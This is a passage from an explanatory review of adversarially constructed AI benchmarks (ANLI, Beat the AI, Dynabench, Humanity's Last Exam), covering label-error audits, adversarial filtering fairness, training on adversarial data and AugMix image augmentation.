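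|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT | RoBERTa group | Stronger RoBERTa group |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

In rounds 2 and 3, when the model disagreed with the writer's label, verifiers confirmed that the model was wrong only about half the time. Without verification, the later models would have seemed to fail about twice as often as they did.

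The verified error rate fell by more than half after round 1, which suggests that the new models were harder to fool. It rose slightly in round 3, but that round used a wider range of texts, and on Wikipedia contexts alone the rate fell again, to 6.9%. The average number of tries is weaker evidence, because the limit rose from 5 to 10 after round 1, which would have raised the average even against the same model.

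The writers' targets also changed between rounds. An expert annotated 500 items from each round and found that 38% in round 1 involved numbers, such as dates and ages. In round 3, the share was only 10% according to the published table, or 17% according to the text. Retraining may have fixed some of the models' weaknesses with numbers, but the new contexts could also explain the drop, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates.

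The BERT model from round 1 scores 0% on the round 1 test set because the set contains only items that it got wrong. A model that was right 99% of the time would also score zero on a collection of its own errors, so this score doesn't measure BERT's general ability. In the later rounds, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models for each attempt, and only that model had to get the item wrong, but the others usually got it wrong too. The RoBERTa adversaries scored 19.3% on the round 2 test and 20.4% on the round 3 test, while guessing would score about 33%. Nie and colleagues conclude that writers had found weaknesses shared by RoBERTa models in general.

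BERT models trained on the earlier rounds scored higher than RoBERTa on these two tests, at 32.6% and 33.4%, although RoBERTa is better on ordinary inference data. Rankings on such a test can therefore depend on which model the writers tried to fool.

Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set to keep models from succeeding by learning individual writers' habits. When RoBERTa had trained only on other datasets, it did about as well on these writers' items as on the whole test. After it had also trained on ANLI, it scored 53.7% on the whole test but 49.7% on the reserved writers' items. They call such differences negligible, but the gap appeared only after RoBERTa had trained on other writers' items, which suggests that it had learned something about those writers' style.

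The writers also left some annotation artifacts. A RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses from SNLI and a similar dataset, without the contexts, scored at or below chance on ANLI, so the old cues no longer worked. But a model trained on hypotheses from all the datasets, including ANLI, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of a model that was also given the contexts. Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the tests are hard. It also means a model could get most of its score on those rounds without doing the task.

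### Three adversaries of increasing strength

Both the contexts and the adversary changed between rounds of ANLI, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a stronger adversary. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran the same task separately with three models trained on the reading benchmark SQuAD: BiDAF (an older reading model), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

The writer reads a passage, asks a question about it and highlights the answer. The model then picks an answer from the same passage. If the F1 score between the two answers is above 40%, the model wins and the writer has to try again. This threshold prevents writers from winning on trivial differences. For example, if the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", two of the model's three words are correct and they include both of the writer's words, so the F1 score is 80% and the model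 wins.

Workers first had to pass a training task that the researchers reviewed by hand. They then earned $2 for each task of up to five winning questions. The project collected 12,000 questions per model and cost about $27,000 in total, or 75 cents per question.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score on SQuAD | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| How often writers beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
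| Questions that other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 score on the test questions | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |
| Exact answers by the same model, retrained | 11.6% | 18.9% | 16.1% |

The team kept a question in the test sets only if it was answerable, meaning that at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. Even among these questions, people did worse on the ones written against stronger models. To get a wrong answer from a stronger model, writers apparently had to ask questions that were also harder for people.

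The success rates of 44% to 59% aren't comparable with ANLI's verified error rates, which are much lower. Bartolo and colleagues counted successes before anyone checked the questions, and their writers had passed a screening. Their models also had to pick a phrase from a passage, which allows many more wrong answers than choosing among ANLI's three labels.

The last row of the table shows how much the questions depend on one particular copy of a model. By design, each adversary got none of the questions in its own test set exactly right. When the team retrained each adversary on the same data with only the random seed changed, it got 12% to 19% exactly right. So some of the errors the writers had found were specific to one training run. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as adversaries, as Nie and colleagues did in their later rounds.

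Questions written against a weak model also become outdated. RoBERTa, trained only on SQuAD, scored an F1 of 64.3% on the questions written against BiDAF but 26.7% on those written against RoBERTa. After training on all the adversarial questions as well, it scored 74.1% on the BiDAF set, close to the human score of 78.5%.

The questions also differed in wording. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the set written against RoBERTa. Writers had been told to avoid the passage's wording, but the overlap also shrank slightly from the set written against BiDAF to the one written against RoBERTa, under the same instructions. The adversarial sets also had more questions with "why" and "which" than SQuAD, and fewer with "when" and "how".

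### Dynabench

Nie and Bartolo later worked with Kiela and colleagues on Dynabench, a shared, open-source platform for the method. A person opens a task in a web browser, writes an example and gets the model's answer almost immediately. The page displays the probabilities and can highlight which words most influenced the answer. The writer can explain why the model might have failed, and other people then check the example. Researchers can invite volunteers or connect the platform to a crowdsourcing service.

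The platform started with four tasks. The first two continued the work of ANLI and *Beat the AI*.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The validated model error rate, or vMER, is defined as

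$$\text{vMER}=\frac{\text{model errors confirmed by other people}}{\text{all examples}}.$$

A lower rate is meant to show that a model is better, but the rate also depends on who writes the examples, how much they earn and how many tries they get. The hate speech task, for instance, used trained analysts instead of crowd workers, which may partly explain its high rate. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing rates across tasks because the models and interfaces differ.

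Dynabench's error rate for natural language inference, 33.2%, is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results from ANLI. ANLI's three rounds had 169,265 items and an overall verified error rate of 9.5%. Dynabench lists about 1,000 more examples, and even if the model had failed on all of them, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The 33.2% must therefore cover only some of the examples or use a different count. Anyone who reports such a rate should state which attempts the denominator includes.

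For the sentiment task, the team compared two ways of writing sentences. One group edited a sentence from a real product or service review until the model misclassified it, and the other wrote sentences from scratch. Editing worked better. The workers generally changed the review sentences substantially, and the results were more linguistically diverse than the sentences written from scratch. This is probably because real reviews supply a range of topics and phrasings that people don't think of on their own. People writing without them can fall into repetition, as SNLI's writers did with words like "nobody".

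The hate speech analysts also made minimal edits to about half of the entries in the last three rounds to reverse their labels, as in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. Each pair of original and edited entries showed more precisely where the model's boundary between hateful and acceptable statements was.

At first, the platform handled only tasks where a program can easily tell whether an answer is wrong. For open-ended text, Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the writer whether the model's answer is good enough, or turning the task into a multiple-choice question. They also recommend testing new models on all rounds and on good fixed tests. If writers concentrate on one weakness at a time, a model that improves on the latest round may have got worse on earlier ones.

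An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models improved, but argued that the benchmarks could still be a bargain if they lasted longer. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, later took over their platform, Dynabench.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Kiela and colleagues also predicted that finding model errors would increasingly require experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) relies on them almost entirely. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from hummingbird anatomy to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, and 41% are about mathematics. About a quarter are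 multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

Each contributor submitted a question with its answer and a detailed solution. The question then went through these stages:

1. **Model check.** Several leading models tried the question. A question with an exact answer passed only if the models couldn't solve it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. If a model got the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.
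2. **First review.** One to three people with graduate degrees in the field graded the question against a standard rubric and suggested improvements.
3. **Final approval.** Organizers and trained expert reviewers chose from the questions that had done well in the first review.

The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the counts:

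| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | More than 70,000 | |
| Questions sent to reviewers | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after the first review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 | 42% |

The organizers also kept a private set, so the last percentage understates how many candidates they accepted. The 19% is close to ANLI's rate of apparent errors in the later rounds, but the questions, models and writers were too different for the comparison to mean much.

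Reviewers also rejected some questions that contained no errors. A contributor recalls in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that he and his son asked models to calculate hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 4, for example, is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴ = 27,648. They found fairly low numbers for which every model failed, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. Without such rejections, a test of expert knowledge could fill up with long calculations that models get wrong.

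Expert writers are expensive. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. These prizes total $500,000, or $200 per question in the public set, compared with about a dollar per ANLI example. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. After the release, the organizers asked the public to report problems, since expert review doesn't catch every wrong answer.

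### How scores on the exam rose

In the first published results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 scored 8.0%, and o3-mini scored highest at 13.4%. o3-mini can't process images, so it answered only the questions without them. Phan and colleagues point out that scores were low partly because the screening removed questions that models could answer.

The scores were above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A model that solves a question one time in ten will usually fail during screening and may succeed later. For the same reason, Phan and colleagues caution that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

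Phan and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 89%. Phan and colleagues interpret such results as showing that models fail to recognize difficult questions, but the screening probably exaggerated the problem. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and a test made up of those errors would make it look very overconfident. GPT-5, which came out after the test was finished, had a calibration error of 50%.

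Later models did much better. On the full set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about another reasoning benchmark, put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in February 2026. Progress was fast, but in early 2025 Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. The best score is probably higher now, since stronger models have come out since February.

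Some of the increase could come from contamination, because anyone has been able to download the 2,500 questions since early 2025. The *Nature* version lists later models separately for this reason. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private sets is one way to check for contamination.

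## Checking whether adversarially chosen items are sound and fair

Filtering and adversarial writing collect mislabelled items along with hard ones, and the share of wrong labels grows as the adversary model gets better. The choice of adversary can also disadvantage some of the tested models. These test sets therefore need checks that ordinary ones don't need.

### How selection concentrates wrong labels

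Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong label, and an evaluator keeps only the items that a model fails. The model gets some of the 980 sound items wrong. It also "fails" the 20 mislabelled ones, because the right answer is marked as an error.

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Mislabelled items kept | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
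| 98% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

With $e$ for the share of wrong labels in the pool and $a$ for the model's accuracy on sound items, the share of wrong labels among the kept items is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

The formula assumes that the model almost never matches a wrong label, which is reasonable when a question has many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, any mistake matches the wrong label. The 90% model would then match about 2 of the 20, and the share would be 16% instead of 17%. If the writer and the model share a misconception, the model also matches the wrong label, so the item counts as solved and doesn't enter the set.

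A perfect model would score only 83% on the items kept with the 90% model, and about 50% on those kept with the 98% model. Human review would also leave more wrong labels in the second set. If reviewers catch 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject 5% of the sound items, 2% of the remaining labels will be wrong in the first set and 10% in the second. In practice, ANLI's verifiers found large proportions of bad items in the later rounds.

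Using more adversaries can make the problem worse. If two models are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, keeping only the items both fail leaves about 10 sound items beside the 20 mislabelled ones. Keeping the items that at least one model fails leaves 186 sound items, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Real models share many mistakes, so the difference between the two rules is smaller in practice, but keeping only the items that every model fails is still the riskiest.

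### Eighteen adversaries on four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much a filtered test depends on its adversary. They used four datasets and 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

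"Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair" adapts AFLite, a method that deletes items whose answers simple classifiers can predict, so that it filters only the evaluation items and never trains on them. The paper uses each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, producing 18 filtered versions of every dataset. It then scores fully trained copies of all the models on every version, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs. In most cases, the first round of filtering alone removed more than half of the items.

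Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI dataset, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of the DeBERTa model. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would score about 33%. Scores fell less on the two commonsense datasets, where most models stayed far above chance. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. This may be because filtering with a weak adversary keeps items that mislead weak models in particular, while a strong adversary solves those items, so filtering removes them.

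The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Close scores could explain this even if the filter didn't favour any model. On the filtered versions, all the scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. Many of the models were also close before filtering, with 11 of the 18 scoring between 91.0% and 93.1% on the original SNLI. On Cosmos QA, where the original scores ranged from 41.6% to 87.6%, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, though the exact order varied. Whatever the cause, a ranking on a heavily filtered set is poor evidence about which model is better.

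The results are harder to attribute to chance when the adversary used to filter the items and the tested model share a base model, which is the pretrained model that developers adapt for a particular task. In these cases, the tested models dropped several places in the ranking, except for the very weakest, which had no room to fall. None rose. Random shuffling would lower the strongest models, which have little room to rise, but it would also raise many of the weaker ones. The earlier evidence from HellaSwag and SNLI was mixed, but it covered only a few models, so this broader comparison should count for more.

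Phang and colleagues also checked how well people agreed on the surviving items in MNLI and SNLI. Five people had labelled each evaluation item, and at least three had to agree for it to enter the dataset. Agreement was high on the items removed in the first round and lower on those that survived, and it fell further as adversaries got stronger. We can't tell from the agreement figures whether the surviving items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If three people chose "entailment" and two chose "neutral", accuracy counts a model's "neutral" answer as wrong. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers.

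### Which problems appear in human-written sets

They also trained models on ordinary data for each task, then tested them on ANLI and on the reading questions from *Beat the AI*. The human-written items were harder for every model, especially when the writers had worked against a stronger adversary. Most models did no better than chance on the second and third rounds of ANLI, though the largest versions of DeBERTa did.

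The datasets also seemed to penalize the model used as the adversary. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those two rounds, which writers had aimed at RoBERTa models. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy, so the mistakes it shared with the adversaries must come at least partly from the base model or the ordinary training data, not only from one training run. But this evidence is tentative, because only two of the adversaries used for these datasets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models.

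Changes in ranking were less apparent on the human-written sets, where stronger models generally still did better. That may be because the adversaries were weaker than those that disrupted the rankings most in the filtering experiments, so this result doesn't show that human writers avoid the problem.

Phang and colleagues didn't measure annotator agreement on these sets. The closest evidence is that people also did worse on the *Beat the AI* questions written against stronger models, but those questions weren't necessarily ambiguous.

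### Does adversarial selection make a valid test?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They agree with critics that standard benchmarks are too easy and full of artifacts, but think a benchmark should fix these problems directly. It should test the whole range of skills the task requires, have reliable labels, detect small differences between models, and discourage harmful social bias. Choosing items that a model fails does not guarantee any of these.

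One of Bowman and Dahl's objections is that such a test can reward a model for differing from the adversary rather than for being better. Suppose the adversary fails 100 of 1,000 items, and those 100 become the test. Model B fails 100 of the original items, 30 of which are in the test, so it scores 70%. Model C fails only 80, but 60 of them are in the test, so it scores 40%. C is more accurate on the original items but scores 30 points lower on the test because its mistakes resemble the adversary's. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to train the adversary.

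They also warn that selection can remove items that test skills the adversary already has. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, few sound items about negation will survive, and the test won't reveal that a later model ignores the word "not". The finished set may be very hard but cover only a small part of the task.

Bowman and Dahl's account of labels helps to interpret the low agreement that Phang and colleagues found. A label can be unreliable because an annotator was careless, the guidelines were unclear, or people reasonably read a text differently. As an example of reasonable disagreement, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. More labels per item can correct carelessness, and a pilot study can expose unclear guidelines, but reasonable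 disagreement remains even with excellent annotators. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the items in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. A filter that favours disputed items will increase this share.

The best argument for selecting hard items is probably that it saves money. An improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does one from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand items can detect the first improvement, but that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. They think the field should weigh that against the research effort wasted on poor benchmarks. But many evaluators don't have that much money, and they can afford a hard set of moderate size instead.

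Kiela and colleagues anticipate several of these objections in their paper on Dynabench and concede part of each. They accept that adversarial writing may produce unnatural text, and recommend evaluating on both adversarial and ordinary data, with the latter preferably occurring naturally. This would also limit the loss of skills from the test, since the ordinary data would still include items the adversary can answer.

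One proposed remedy for items that depend too much on one adversary is to use several models with different architectures and random seeds. Dynabench's fourth round of inference data used two architectures for this reason. Phang and colleagues agree that a mixture might reduce the penalty and steady the rankings. But it would cost more and wouldn't fix the low agreement they found with every adversary.

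Kiela and colleagues say that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. They assume that a group of good current models makes mistakes close enough to those of future models, but admit there is no guarantee. This assumption calls for caution, because BERT solved most of SWAG, a set that had been filtered against simpler models.

They are less worried that scores from different rounds can't be compared. Machine translation researchers already accept that a score on the 2016 edition of their annual test isn't comparable with one from 2014. This answers the objection about comparisons over time, but not the one about models B and C, which took the same test.

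Much of the disagreement is about what the score is for. Kiela and colleagues care most about worst-case performance, while Bowman and Dahl want a higher score to mean that a model is better at the task. Bowman and Dahl still see a role for adversarial competitions in which people attack each of several systems separately and compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each, so that no system is tested on items aimed at another.

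### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam sent questions to reviewers only after leading models had failed them, so one would expect questions with wrong official answers to accumulate. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature. FutureHouse used its own agent and independent experts to check all 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

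One of the questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only a handful of atoms of it have ever existed, that theory predicts it is a solid rather than a gas, and that geochemists don't count it as terrestrial matter. A model that gave the ordinary answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the screening. Expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

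Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. The choice of rule may therefore explain much of the difference between the two estimates, although the sets of questions differed. They also described 18% as normal for difficult expert-level benchmarks. That may be true, but a question on which experts disagree is still unsuitable for a test that accepts one exact answer.

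Only a small share of the contributors' answers had to be wrong to produce such a rate. If 2,300 of the roughly 70,000 attempts to defeat the models (just over 3%) had wrong answers and all of these succeeded, they would make up 18% of the 13,000 questions that reviewers received. This is only an illustration, since the reviewers then removed some of the errors and the 18% comes from one group of subjects.

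FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of chemistry and biology questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution, and several models each tried the question eight times. A second group of experts made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections. The result was 668 questions accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 left as uncertain.

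The 1,832 questions outside the group of 668 aren't necessarily bad. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, and an uncertain question may still be sound. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the tested models on the questions without images. The last two columns cover only the questions in this set whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

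| Model | All, original | All, verified edition | Changed, original | Changed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Overall scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, and scores on the changed questions rose by 30 to 40. The ratio of these gains suggests that Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions. The errors had lowered every model's score, but correcting them left the overall ranking unchanged. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

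The corrected questions were also easier than the rest, especially for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 29% of the whole verified edition. Selecting questions that models fail would produce this difference, because a fairly easy question can enter the exam if its official answer is wrong.

Another possible explanation is that some of the new labels may lean towards what models tend to say, because the repair process used model answers as supporting evidence. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, one of which was in the comparison. They had experts make the final decisions and say agreement between models isn't proof of correctness. An independent group could settle the question by answering a sample of the changed items without seeing either label.

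Some corrections are also open to dispute. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share accepted when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two steps. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

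The corrections also changed how overconfident the models appeared. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Repairing faulty wording raised models' confidence by about 2 to 11 points on average. Low confidence may therefore help to find unclear questions, but it won't reveal a clear question with a wrong label, because a model can be confident in the correct answer.

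### A checklist for adversarial sets

1. Use several unrelated adversary models, and rank none of them on the finished set. They should differ in developer, architecture and training data as far as anyone can tell. The exclusion should extend to models built on the same base. Decide in advance how many adversaries must fail an item, and publish the number.
2. Collect a control set without a model. For a filtered dataset, this can be a random sample taken before filtering. For a written one, the same people should write under the same instructions and for similar pay, but without seeing any model's answers. If models rank differently on the two sets, the adversary may have caused the difference.
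3. Have new people verify every item that all the tested models fail. They should answer it before they see the gold label, and they should have enough time to do so properly. Mix in some items that models got right, so that reviewers can't assume each one is suspect. This also finds wrong labels that models happen to match, which a review of failures alone would miss. Items on which several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer should come first.
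4. Check that the set still covers the intended skill. List the parts of the skill before collection begins, and count the items for each part before and after selection. If questions about negation fall from 12% of the pool to 1% of the test, add some back from the control set and report their scores separately.

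## Training on variants

Developers also train models on variants, for two reasons. The first is to add some inputs that a model will receive but that ordinary training data lacks, such as noisy photographs or new mazes. The second is to correct known mistakes. For example, if a model makes mistakes with negation, developers can add items about negation to its training data. In both cases, the model usually gets better at the kind of variant it trained on, but it may not get better at anything else.

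### What each round of ANLI taught

ANLI, the inference dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, was designed to help fix the weaknesses it exposed. After each round of writing, Nie and colleagues trained new models on the items people had written. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent as they added each round to its training data. SNLI and MNLI are inference datasets whose writers were not trying to fool a model.

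| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| Plus round 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| Plus round 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

Training on round 1 helped very little on the other two rounds. Training on round 2 added about 13 points on each of the tests for rounds 1 and 2, which both used Wikipedia contexts, but only 4 on the test for round 3, which also used news, fiction and other sources. So the gains were largest where the test resembled the new training data.

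The jump from 0% to 44.2% overstates what BERT learned from round 1. The original model scores zero by design, and a copy retrained on the same data would probably have scored above zero without learning anything new.

Nie and colleagues also replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal number of ANLI items. Accuracy on ANLI rose by 9 to 28 points, depending on the round and the amount of data, while accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by half a point or less. They concluded that adversarial items are more efficient training data. The ANLI scores support this, but the small changes on SNLI and MNLI went in both directions.

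A set of stress tests, each aimed at one known weakness, shows more clearly what the training repaired. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. It changed accuracy by less than a point on negation, spelling errors, long sentences and misleading word overlap. The people who wrote ANLI's examples had relied heavily on numbers in the first two rounds, so the largest improvement was in a skill they had often targeted.

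Model errors that other people had verified were much more useful for training than the same number of unverified ones, especially in the later rounds.

### One adversarial round or twenty

ANLI differs from SNLI in more than its use of an adversary. For instance, its contexts are longer and come from other sources. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) isolated the adversary's effect by randomly assigning workers to write questions either in the usual way or while trying to fool a model. Differences between the two sets of questions should therefore come from the procedure and not from the writers.

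Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets than models trained on the ordinary questions, but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 such datasets when trained on the ordinary questions. A developer who tested only on adversarial questions would have seen only the improvement.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round was too short. A model improves after each round, which forces writers to look for new weaknesses, so many rounds together might cover most of a task. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books. Workers wrote statements about these paragraphs that were either entailed or not entailed, under one of three conditions:

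- **No model.** The workers wrote without seeing any model's answers.
- **Fixed model.** They tried to fool the same RoBERTa model in every round.
- **Updated model.** They tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after each round on everything collected so far.

Each condition produced 11,000 statements, and about 7,000 to 7,700 remained after other workers checked the labels. The team then trained a model on each set and tested it on 979 new statements about the same paragraphs. Researchers wrote these to be varied and difficult but didn't use a model to select them, so the test's design didn't favour adversarial training.

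For the first four rounds, the statements written with no model gave the highest accuracy, but it soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the data written with the updated model was significantly better than the other two sets. The best model trained on it scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. A different model, ALBERT, also scored highest with this data, at 85.8%, compared with 84.6% with the fixed model's data and 83.1% with ordinary statements.

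Wallace and colleagues attribute the advantage to greater variety, more complex sentences and fewer annotation artifacts. Their evidence for fewer artifacts is that a classifier that saw only the statements, without the paragraphs, got 75.4% right on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the updated model's data. But uneven labels could account for much of this difference, since always guessing the more common label would score about 58.5% on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the updated model's data.

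The adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each, so with a small budget, ordinary statements are both cheaper and better for accuracy. With a large budget, adversarial statements can still be worth the price, because adding more ordinary ones had almost stopped helping.

The two studies' seemingly conflicting results are compatible, because Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data was better in the early rounds. The later advantage of adversarial data appeared on new statements about paragraphs that the models had trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tested the same models on two outside datasets, HANS and part of MNLI, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as no additional training. Many adversarial rounds therefore improved coverage of the ten paragraphs without improving inference on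 other texts. A larger project with thousands of paragraphs might do better, but the experiment can't establish that.

### AugMix

Augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, is still a dominant way to make image classifiers more robust to corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Training directly on one kind of damage often works only for that kind. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on others. Their own method tries to prevent this by combining simple changes in many random ways:

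1. The program makes three altered copies of an image. Each copy goes through a random chain of one to three operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. It blends the three copies with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

With $x$ for the original, $h_i(x)$ for the three altered copies, $w_i$ for their weights (which add up to 1) and $m$ for the original's weight, the new image is

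$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,h_i(x).$$

Blending keeps the image recognizable, whereas a long chain of operations can distort it beyond recognition. Training uses two such images alongside each original, and adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the three differ:

$$\mathcal L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_{\text{mix}1};p_{\text{mix}2}).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss for the correct label $y$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this divergence in the total loss.

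On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one classifier's error fell from 26.9% to 17.0% with a single random chain, to 13.1% with blending, and to 11.2% when the penalty was added. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images also fell slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded from training every operation that overlapped with the tested corruptions, including changes to contrast and brightness, and they used no noise or blur. The improvement therefore seemed to extend to corruptions the models had not seen in training.

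### Similar corruptions under different names

Two operations with different names can produce similar images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes helped a lot, but colour changes didn't. An image blended with shifted copies of itself looks blurred, so the classifiers trained with geometric changes had in effect trained on something like motion blur. AugMix makes blends of this kind, and motion blur is one of the corruptions on which it helped most.

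To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each transformation changes the internal features of a trained classifier, averaged over many images. With $f$ for this average change, the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption $c$ is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

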